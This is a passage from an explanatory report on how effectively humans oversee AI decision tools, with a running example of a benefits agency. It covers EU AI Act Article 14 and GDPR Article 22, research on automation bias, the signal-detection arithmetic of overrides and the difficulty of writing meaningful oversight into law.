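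The AI Act fits this conclusion poorly. In the European Commission's text of Article 14, the two-person check on biometric matches counts as an oversight measure even though it is a gate. The human decision-makers mentioned in paragraph 4(b) are also gates. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to interpret the Act's terms, so these examples don't refute their taxonomy. Their further claim that oversight in the Act's sense is a form of on-the-loop involvement is harder to defend.

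Baum and Laux are more convincing about the strain of holding both roles. Someone who has to keep a process moving is badly placed to criticise it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the tool that ranks them. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Baum and Laux suggest that the organisation either place an independent overseer in the systemic or compliance layer, or design the system to show where the operator's judgements depart from an independent benchmark. They expect both remedies to reduce the tension but not remove it.

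Their reading of Article 22 of the GDPR is also open to dispute. They argue that its wording requires only that a human be present in the decision chain, which a perfunctory gate can satisfy, while the AI Act requires the human to be effective. A well-run switch under the AI Act might then protect people better than the gate that the GDPR seems to demand. Their point about the wording is fair, but the data protection authorities' guidelines already rule out token reviews such as a perfunctory gate.

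If the benefits agency replaced its gate with a five o'clock deadline, most refusals would go out without anyone having considered them. Each of those would look like a solely automated decision, and the agency would need a law authorising it. An agency could therefore bring itself under Article 22 by improving its oversight in Baum and Laux's sense.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

An overseer's place determines what happens when they do nothing. Sterz and colleagues ask what an overseer needs to act usefully. They start from the aim of reducing risk and arrive at four conditions.

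*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch has none, and neither does someone whose stop button is broken or whose objections the organisation ignores. An option such as halting a whole production line still counts, even if it is unattractive. The amount of power needed varies with the system. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report the fault.

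*Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of one's situation, which need not be perfect. The overseer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. Recognising some risks also requires social or cultural knowledge.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Exhaustion, drugs or the job itself can take this ability away. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the overseer lacks self-control through no fault of their own. An overseer who acts quickly can still have self-control, and Sterz and colleagues include someone who slams a stop button by reflex.

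*Fitting intentions* means the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions tool might have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job needs, but use them to disadvantage applicants of colour.

Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On their account, an effective overseer is a person who is morally responsible for reducing the risk and has fitting intentions. Someone who lacks any one of those three abilities is therefore not morally responsible for failing to reduce the risk, even if their contract requires them to reduce it. Competence is not a separate requirement because its role is to help a person gain and keep the other abilities.

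The conditions are easier to state than to verify. Sterz and colleagues say that overseers have enough epistemic access if they know enough to achieve their objectives. An agency can't confirm that without evidence of how well its official performs, but it wanted to predict that performance. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that different settings require different amounts of knowledge and power. The conditions are more useful for diagnosing problems, since a broken stop button or an impossible caseload is easy to recognise.

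### Fink's markers and the text of Article 14

In a 2026 commentary on Article 14, Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden, groups the AI Act's requirements under three markers. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* lists them as the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system and working environment. Authority resembles causal power and comprehension resembles epistemic access, but environment has no exact counterpart among the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure and job design as factors that help or hinder the conditions, whereas Fink makes the workplace a separate marker.

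The table compares both schemes with the five abilities in Article 14(4). Sterz and colleagues matched their conditions to the article themselves, while the last column is based on the ordinary meaning of Fink's markers.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Condition | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Epistemic access | Comprehension |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control | Comprehension, environment |
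| (c) Interpret the output | Epistemic access | Comprehension |
| (d) Disregard or override an output | Causal power, self-control | Authority |
| (e) Intervene in the system or stop it | Causal power, self-control | Authority |
| No direct counterpart | Fitting intentions | Most of environment |

Even a conscientious provider has limited control over the last row. A software company can supply an override button and a clear screen, but it does not set the official's targets or caseload. The deployer does, and its duty under Article 26 to give overseers "necessary support" is the closest the Act comes to regulating the working environment. Fitting intentions have even less basis in the text. Sterz and colleagues note that the Act's large penalties encourage compliance, but the threat of fines against the agency may not influence an official whose manager counts completed files.

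They also find a gap within epistemic access, because Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but not its input. An official who correctly reads "refuse, 0.71" may still not know that the tool used last year's tax return.

### What fails at 29 seconds per case

The benefits official who has to get through 1,000 applications in a day loses epistemic access first. To find out whether a refusal is wrong, the official would have to open the file, compare the tool's output with the tax and employment records, and perhaps notice a letter that explains the discrepancy. Half a minute per application is enough to read the recommendation and little else. More training would not help much, because the official lacks knowledge of the particular case.

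The official's self-control probably fails during the day. Nobody, however strong-willed, can give a thousand similar files the same attention over eight hours without a break.

The override button works, so the overseer formally still has causal power. But suppose the agency requires a written justification for each override, and the form takes five minutes. One override then uses up the time for ten other applications, and twenty overrides leave about 23 seconds for each of the rest. Sterz and colleagues warn that reporting requirements can also affect motives, because people who have to file a report after overriding a system may leave a bad output alone if they doubt they could explain the change well enough.

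The official may start the day with excellent intentions, and intentions are the only condition that the arithmetic does not settle. But a volume target like the one Robodebt staff worked under would gradually weaken them.

In Fink's terms, the official has formal authority and may understand the tool in general, but works in an environment that makes that authority and understanding nearly useless. According to Leiden University, Fink says officials are set up for failure when they are formally accountable but lack the time or understanding to influence decisions.

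### Redesigning the official's job

The most direct remedy is to reduce each official's workload. Suppose a proper review takes ten minutes and an official can spend six hours a day reviewing. One official can review 36 cases a day, so the agency would need 28 officials to review all 1,000. Few agencies would pay for that after buying a tool to save labour.

A cheaper plan treats grants and refusals differently. If the tool recommends granting 800 claims a day and refusing or investigating 200, six officials can review all 200 plus 16 of the grants. The officials would be gates for refusals, where an error can leave someone without money for rent, and asynchronous switches for grants, reading a random sample to look for patterns. Wrong grants can also do harm, because applicants may have to repay the money, and a daily sample of 16 will miss most of them. The agency would probably still need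 legal authority for the automatic grants, because they have legal effects too.

Overseers need to think about which cases to check, because people given an oversight job tend to slip back into doing the job the machine has taken over. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with twelve experienced graders from computer science and psychology. The graders had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer again and comparing the result with the AI's. One said afterwards, "I reverted to old habits of grading exams". These graders found the approach frustrating and decided that checking everything was impossible.

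They then looked for better uses of the time. Some focused on extreme cases, such as answers with no points or full points, where they expected the AI to do worst. Others looked for students who had just missed passing because of a harsh mark. One grader who did this felt better about the work than colleagues who looked for points to take away.

The graders' paper designs for an ideal interface included filters, ways to sort answers and AI confidence scores. Two of the four groups deliberately left out the option to accept or reject each test and provided only a button to finish the whole task. In Baum and Laux's terms, this changed their role from gate to switch, because a mark would stand unless someone changed it. Another idea was to separate finding errors from fixing them, so that correcting one answer did not draw the overseer back into marking the rest.

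The benefits agency could borrow the filters straight away. It should be more careful with the missing "accept" button, since refusals that go out unread raise the Article 22 problem. It should also pick a share of the review list at random, because choosing every case by the tool's confidence scores would steer officials away from the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The workshops are weak evidence that any of this catches more errors, because they were short and nobody built or tested the designs.

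The order in which information appears also matters. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who see a system's output first then notice mainly the facts that fit it. An official could record a provisional view of a file before seeing the recommendation. This keeps the official's judgement more independent, but it takes extra time and causes some irritation with the software. It is practical at 36 cases a day but not at 1,000.

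To have authority, an overseer needs a redesigned system as well as time. Herrmann (2026), who works outside the Baum and Langer group, describes interventions well beyond a stop button in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*. When deciding an individual case, a person might reject an output, modify it, or change the data, threshold or rule behind it for that case alone. They might also test a changed rule to see its effects, or apply it for a while to future cases of a certain type. In one example, a plant operator doubts an AI warning that a pump is about to fail. She raises the threshold for warnings, then checks whether the higher setting would still have caught earlier failures.

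With similar powers, a benefits official who kept seeing the tool treat a two-week gap between jobs as suspicious could suspend that rule for a month and check the effect on old files. Herrmann also thinks intervention should be an exception, and that the organisation should replace or reconfigure a system if people routinely have to step in. An official who overrules forty refusals a week for the same reason has found a fault that somebody should repair, and continuing to overrule them one by one wastes the official's time.

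### What a better interface cannot supply

Faas and colleagues (2026) studied overseers over a longer period. Eight tutors oversaw an assistant used by 159 students, each giving feedback on at least five conversations a week. No human could have followed all 2,493 interactions in real time. The tutors found the load manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they worked, but they complained that the work was repetitive, that they felt cut off from the students, and that they could not tell whether their feedback changed anything.

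In week nine the researchers introduced a new interface. Tutors most valued its filter, which let them choose which conversations to review, and its sharing page, where they could show each other interesting ones. In questionnaires, all but one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery by the end, and the other reported no change. Ratings of how sociable the work felt mostly stayed level or fell, perhaps because the sharing page made tutors notice the contact they had been missing. Only eight people took part, and they used the interface for about three weeks, so these results can only guide further research.

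The tutors continued to doubt that their feedback had an impact because they were largely right. The lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before letting it affect students, so the team used it only once to change the assistant. The tutors had very little causal power, and a better screen could not give them more. A benefits agency would make the same mistake if it collected its officials' reports about the tool and never told them what it had done in response.

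The tutors also disagreed about what a good answer was. One realised they had objected to something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Several asked for a common standard, partly for fairness. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and show where reviewers disagree, but someone in the organisation has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it. Likewise, six officials reviewing unemployment benefit claims with ten minutes per file will still reach contradictory results if nobody has decided whether an applicant who missed an interview because of illness should lose the payment.

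## How well do human overseers perform?

A common standard and ten minutes per file would give the benefits officials a fair chance of catching the tool's mistakes. Whether they would actually catch them is an empirical question, and the relevant research began in factories and cockpits, long before AI oversight became a concern.

### What automation leaves for people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate industrial plants partly because they think operators are unreliable, yet leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators also have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but they have had little chance to practise because a computer handles routine control.

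Bainbridge thought that checking the machine's decisions was a worse problem, and called it "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check them. If the computer weighs more factors than the person can, and does so faster, the person can only judge whether each decision looks acceptable.

The benefits official is somewhat better placed because the tool applies rules the official knows to records the official can open. But with 29 seconds per application, the official can again judge only whether a refusal looks acceptable.

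People also struggle to sustain attention. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could monitor a display effectively for no more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

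An official who gets a new application every 29 seconds is busier than someone watching a motionless dial. If 5% of the tool's outputs are wrong, the official sees an error about every ten minutes. But if the supplier improved the tool until only one output in a thousand was wrong, the official would be looking for a single error in a whole day's files, which is much closer to what the vigilance studies tested.

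### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias can lead even alert people to follow a wrong prompt, or to overlook a problem because no prompt appeared. According to *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, professional pilots in flight-simulator studies made both mistakes, with error rates of around 55% in scenarios where the information needed to catch the error was available.

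Much of the newer evidence comes from medicine, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews it. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

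In another experiment, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. A benefits official who relies on the tool's flags could likewise fail to catch claims that it wrongly recommends granting.

Neither experiment measures how large the effect is in a clinic. The researchers used far more AI errors than a working system would produce, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. In a clinic, rarer errors might make readers less alert, but higher stakes might make them more careful.

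Training does not seem to remove the problem. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received a language model's ordinary advice on six written cases, while others received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Although consulting the model was optional, those exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

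The term "automation bias" may also be too narrow. In another experiment, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If people defer to advice in general when they are unsure, a benefits official might be as slow to question a confident colleague as to question an AI system.

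### Hits, misses and false alarms

Experiments on wrong advice test only whether people accept incorrect outputs, but people also overrule correct ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose studying both kinds of mistake with signal detection theory, which describes how people judge whether something is present when the evidence is unclear. In this case, the overseer is trying to detect an error in the tool's output.

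Suppose that 5% of the benefits tool's 1,000 daily outputs are wrong. The official catches 60% of the wrong ones but overturns 10% of the correct ones.

| | Official overrules it | Official lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| **50 wrong outputs** | 30 hits | 20 misses |
| **950 correct outputs** | 95 false alarms | 855 correct acceptances |

The tool alone would make 50 errors. The official corrects 30 of them but introduces 95 new ones, so the agency makes 115 errors, more than twice as many as the tool would make alone.

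The general condition follows from the same count. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $H$ the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs the official overrules) and $F$ the false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs the official overrules). Oversight reduces the number of errors only if missed errors and newly created ones add up to less than the tool's original errors:

$$(1-H)\,p + F\,(1-p) < p$$

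Subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves $F(1-p) < Hp$, or

$$\frac{H}{F} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

With 5% of outputs wrong, the official's overrides reduce the total number of errors only if the hit rate is more than 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times the false-alarm rate, and it is only 6 times. To reduce errors while still catching 30 of them, the official would have to overturn fewer than 30 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 3%.

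The same official could be useful with a worse tool:

| Share of outputs wrong | Errors by the tool alone | Errors with the official | Ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | above 4 |
| 10% | 100 | 130 | above 9 |
| 5% | 50 | 115 | above 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 103 | above 99 |

This official does as much harm as good when about one output in seven is wrong. If the tool becomes more accurate than that, the official does more harm than good unless their own judgement also improves.

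The calculation assumes that every hit ends in the right decision, and that every wrongful override creates one error, which is as bad as one the official misses. In a benefits agency, the two errors are rarely equally bad. Suppose the official reviews only refusals, and leaving an eligible person without money is four times as bad as paying someone who does not qualify. The required ratio falls from 19 to 4.75, so an official with a ratio of 6 would do some good. If wrongful overrides turned grants into refusals, the required ratio would rise instead.

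A colleague could also review the official's overrides and reverse the wrong ones. If the colleague spent ten minutes on each of the 125 overrides and always decided correctly, only the 20 missed errors would remain, but the reviews would add almost 21 hours of work a day.

### Seeing better and demanding more evidence

Langer and colleagues distinguish two factors that determine the hit and false-alarm rates. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The *response threshold* is how much evidence of an error they need before they report it. An official who becomes more suspicious lowers their threshold, so they catch more errors but also overturn more correct outputs, even though their sensitivity is unchanged.

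The standard formulas are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, is zero if someone overrules right and wrong outputs equally often. The threshold, $c$, is above zero if they lean towards letting outputs stand. For the official, $d'$ is about 1.54 and $c$ about 0.51. The official already gives the tool the benefit of the doubt, but not nearly enough.

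*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this theory to people checking AI-assisted work and includes the formula for the best threshold. If 5% of outputs are wrong and missing an error is as bad as overturning a correct output, the official should overrule an output only when the evidence in the file is at least 19 times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is correct. On the usual assumption that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, an official with the same sensitivity would then catch about 6 errors and wrongly overturn 3 or 4 correct outputs, so the agency would make about 47 errors instead of 50.

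Officials who can't reliably tell wrong outputs from correct ones do best by approving almost everything, which looks like rubber-stamping from outside. To do much better, they have to get better at telling the two apart. If ten minutes with each file let officials catch 80% of the errors and wrongly overturn only 2% of correct outputs, 29 errors would remain. These figures are invented, but they show why telling a rushed official to be more critical could make matters worse.

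Interface design can also move the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) examines decision aids built around recommendations and around hypotheses. The design changed how much evidence people required, even when their overall performance looked the same, and it affected subject experts too. Two screens for the benefits tool might therefore lead to the same number of mistakes, but with more wrongful refusals on one and more wrongful payments on the other.

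Counting hits and misses requires knowing which outputs are wrong. This is easy with a misread payslip, but for unfair outputs, Langer and colleagues say, researchers first have to choose a standard of fairness. Without an agreed unbiased outcome, it is also hard for courts to establish that automation bias influenced an overseer's decision, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

### Do people and AI do better together?

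*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally consider small. It was 0.27 in tasks where participants chose among fixed options, as the benefits official does.

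The average conceals a split. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one earlier study, which used the same interface and the same AI accuracy throughout. In two of them the results were as follows:

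| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who knew birds well could probably also tell when the AI had misidentified one. This fits the signal-detection account, because expertise in a task makes an overseer sensitive to errors.

The results look less favourable for oversight today because the experiments used systems from 2023 or earlier. The World Economic Forum piece reports that on a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65% correctly, while the best model rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% in 2026. Benefits decisions differ from science questions, but there are presumably more tasks now on which AI does better alone. The experiments also measured outcomes such as accuracy and quality, so their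 results leave out what a person might add by listening to an applicant or answering for the decision.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had already examined why people add so little. They recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 real cases and was paid more for accurate predictions. Most saw a risk-assessment tool's prediction, presented in one of five ways, and a control group worked without it.

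In Green and Chen's study, four of the five ways of presenting the tool's predictions made people more accurate, but participants in the pretrial task still scored lower on average than the tool (0.768 compared with 0.803, where 1 is perfect). Participants could not judge their own accuracy or the tool's, and did not rely on the tool more when it performed better. They also responded to its predictions in racially biased ways. Because the participants were laypeople, not judges or loan officers, Green and Chen present the results as a warning and not a measurement of professional practice.

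Physicians showed the same pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Sánchez reports that those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

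A newer reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis gives more reason for hope. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that the typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, without practice, and never told them the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included groups that learned the correct outcome after each case. People without this feedback had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

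When people received both feedback and explanations of the AI's outputs, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by about 0.3 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range includes no benefit. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. Feedback without explanations made no clear difference. Similarly, in Green and Chen's experiment, people who learned each outcome but saw no explanation did no better than the control group.

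None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the studies that provided it could explain the difference. Feedback is also harder to arrange in a benefits agency. The official may learn of a wrongful refusal only if the applicant appeals, perhaps months later, and may never learn of a wrongful grant.

### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory tool

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants' scores came either from adding up numbers for five minutes or from a game in which they received money and decided how much to return. The researchers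 then built AI tools to predict these scores. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, while a "fair" version left them out.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third the generic one. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic version might lead them to discriminate.

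The warning made no visible difference. Professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory tool as the fair one. Without AI, their choices favoured women and Germans. With the generic tool, which favoured men and Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair tool removed the bias against men but did not reduce the nationality bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the tool gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the discriminatory tool shifted their choices. People can ignore most of a tool's advice and still be influenced by its bias, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they are judging independently of the tool.

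Participants' pay also depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and nothing rewarded fairness. Most would have earned more by following either tool completely. The 13 participants who took part in later interviews and workshops put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. A benefits official with a target for refusals might behave the same way.

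### Override rates outside the laboratory

Poland once used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to the research institute HIIG, part of the data came from a computer-based interview with fixed answers. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work, for example, offered 22 options. An algorithm then placed about 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

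Clerks could overrule the computer's choice. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, a report on the government's plan to scrap the system, cites early statistics showing that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned an override.

The figure alone does not prove that the clerks failed, just as a log full of approvals would not. It happens to be about the rate at which the rushed benefits official would get the best result from overruling the tool, with 6 good overrides and 3 or 4 bad ones per 1,000 outputs. The official who made matters worse overruled 12.5% of outputs. The reported lack of time and fear of supervisors are stronger evidence that the clerks failed.

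Green and Chen cite studies of the US states of Kentucky and Virginia, where the authorities introduced risk-assessment tools to reduce pretrial detention. Unlike the Polish clerks, judges there often overruled the tools, in this case when they recommended release, and relied on them less over time. The tools produced no significant and lasting rise in releases. The clerks worried about a supervisor, whereas judges are independent and may worry more about releasing someone who then commits a crime.

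A recommendation may change a decision-maker's worries about blame even if it adds no new information. The Minneapolis Fed describes a study by Albright that uses a natural experiment in Kentucky to separate the effect of recommendations from the effect of information. The state had added recommendations to a bail system that already used algorithms. If a recommendation protects decision-makers from blame, they may follow it without believing that it is right.

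Some failures are almost impossible to detect by reviewing outputs one at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out those rates.

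### Where human review has helped

The best results come from tasks in which the AI flags something a person can quickly check. In MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial, researchers assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and that their reading workload was 44% lower. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, and the rate of cancers appearing between screenings was no worse with AI support.

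In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, an AI system marked suspicious spots on the live video. It raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40% to 55%.

These trials show that AI can help doctors. They provide less evidence on whether doctors improve the AI's results, because neither trial had a group in which the AI worked alone. The benefits agency would need that comparison to see what the official contributes.

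Sánchez suggests that the kind of output the AI produces may explain why results were better in mammography and colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can judge a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this directly. If Sánchez is right, a benefits tool that displayed "declared income for March differs from the tax record" would be far easier to oversee than one that displayed "refuse, 0.71".

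Telling people where to look can also help with harder judgements. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Some physicians also received a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating averaged from the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

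The gain is encouraging, though its uncertainty range runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The other models did part of the error detection. If they made the same mistakes as ChatGPT, the green light could make physicians less careful in the cases where ChatGPT was wrong.

In both of Green and Chen's tasks, people did best when they made their own prediction before seeing the tool's and could then revise their answer. This supports having benefits officials record a provisional view before they see the recommendation.

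Another approach is to involve people only when the system's output is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers, designed to include the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them, which produced more accurate decisions in some tasks. A benefits tool could grant clear cases itself and pass on those where the set includes both refusal and investigation. People would still not see the cases where the tool produced a single, wrong answer.

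### Losing the skill to check

A person who lets a machine do the work may gradually become worse at judging that work. Bainbridge saw this in plant operators, whose manual skills declined without use and who found it harder to recall knowledge they seldom needed. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their staff had learned under manual control, which the next generation of operators would have no chance to learn.

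There is still little direct evidence from AI. Sánchez found only one study, which followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI assistance came into routine use. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The drop is worrying because these doctors were specialists and the period was short, but it may not have been a loss of skill. The procedures were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the patients may have differed. The doctors might also have become used to the prompts and paid less attention without them, which a few weeks of unaided work might fix.

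The World Economic Forum piece argues that better AI can weaken oversight because reviewers get less practice. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing what is missing from them. This is a plausible extension of Bainbridge's point, but the piece offers no new data on how quickly such judgement fades. It recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

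Bainbridge had similarly suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. The benefits agency could give each official three files a day with the tool's recommendation hidden. At ten minutes per file, this would take up half an hour of the six hours spent reviewing. Experienced officials could keep up their skills this way, but a new recruit who had never decided claims without the tool would probably need months of unaided casework first.

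## Why is effective oversight hard to write into law?

Suppose a legislator wanted benefits officials to keep in practice by deciding some files without the AI tool. A law requiring three such decisions a day would be easy to enforce, but an agency could comply by giving each official the three simplest files. A law requiring officials to "maintain their skills" would close that loophole, but the agency could not tell in advance whether three files a day were enough.

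Lawyers call "three files a day" a *rule*, because it specifies in advance what people must do. "Maintain their skills" is a *standard*, which leaves a regulator or court to decide afterwards whether they did enough. Both fit oversight badly, because the law is meant to ensure that officials exercise judgement, which leaves little evidence.

### Rules that a signature can satisfy

A precise rule about oversight is easy to write and easy to get round:

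| What a law might require | How an agency could comply without real oversight |
|---|---|
| A named official signs every refusal | The official signs without reading |
| The official spends ten minutes on each file | The official leaves the file open and does something else |
| Two officials confirm each refusal | The second trusts the first |
| The official overrules at least 5% of outputs | The official overrules some at random |

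The AI Act contains one rule of this sort, in Article 14(5), which requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately. An inspector can check that two people signed, but can't tell from the signatures whether the second person compared the faces or relied on the first person's confirmation.

A quota of overrides would penalise careful officials whose tool is rarely wrong. Lawmakers may still find one tempting because rubber-stamping produces a log full of approvals. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that several guidance documents already lean towards a quota, warning that decisions should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often.

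Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions. Read literally, these restrictions don't apply if a person is even nominally involved. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven try to rule out token involvement by requiring "meaningful" human input, but none defines "meaningful" precisely. California's newer rules do better by requiring the reviewer to analyse the output, but an inspector would still have to work out whether the reviewer did so.

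The AI Act's main provision on oversight sets an open standard by requiring that people can "effectively" oversee the system. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, find it unclear how a provider could meet such demands in a product built to save money by deciding autonomously. They wrote about drafts of the Act, but the final text keeps both the word "effectively" and the principle of proportionality, which they see as the source of the standard's flexibility. The expert group whose guidelines preceded the Act even thought that intensive testing might make up for weaker human supervision. The vagueness is therefore partly deliberate, but it still leaves providers unsure what to build.

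### How safe is safe enough?

Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risk, but the Act sets no level at which the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose staff wrongly refused 30 people a day before the benefits tool was introduced, and the tool and its official together now wrongly refuse 20. A safety engineer could call this an improvement, but a human rights lawyer would answer that each of the 20 lost money they were entitled to, and would ask whether the agency could reasonably have prevented the loss.

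In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, a law professor at Hagen, trace this difficulty to the Act's combination of product safety law and fundamental rights law. Product safety law relies on regulators being able to measure harm and compare it with a baseline of acceptable risk, while fundamental rights law requires a judgment about whether an interference with someone's rights is proportionate. The Act applies the methods of product safety law to both safety and fundamental rights.

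Their example, taken from Langer and colleagues, concerns fairness in hiring. A provider promises that its recruitment tool will select every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the overseer has numerical evidence of unfairness. But inviting one more woman would have closed the gap, and the employer may still judge the process fair. The provider's 80% threshold would not bind a court, and EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition. The overseer therefore has three possible benchmarks and no instruction about which to use.

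The Act also does not specify how many wrongful overrides are acceptable for each error caught. Automation bias is the only psychological bias it names. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have minded mistaken overrides less than mistaken deference, because an override keeps the decision in human hands. A provider who acted on that possible preference would design a screen that encourages officials to disagree with the system. The rushed official who already overturned 95 correct outputs a day would then overturn even more.

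### The provider designs, the deployer staffs

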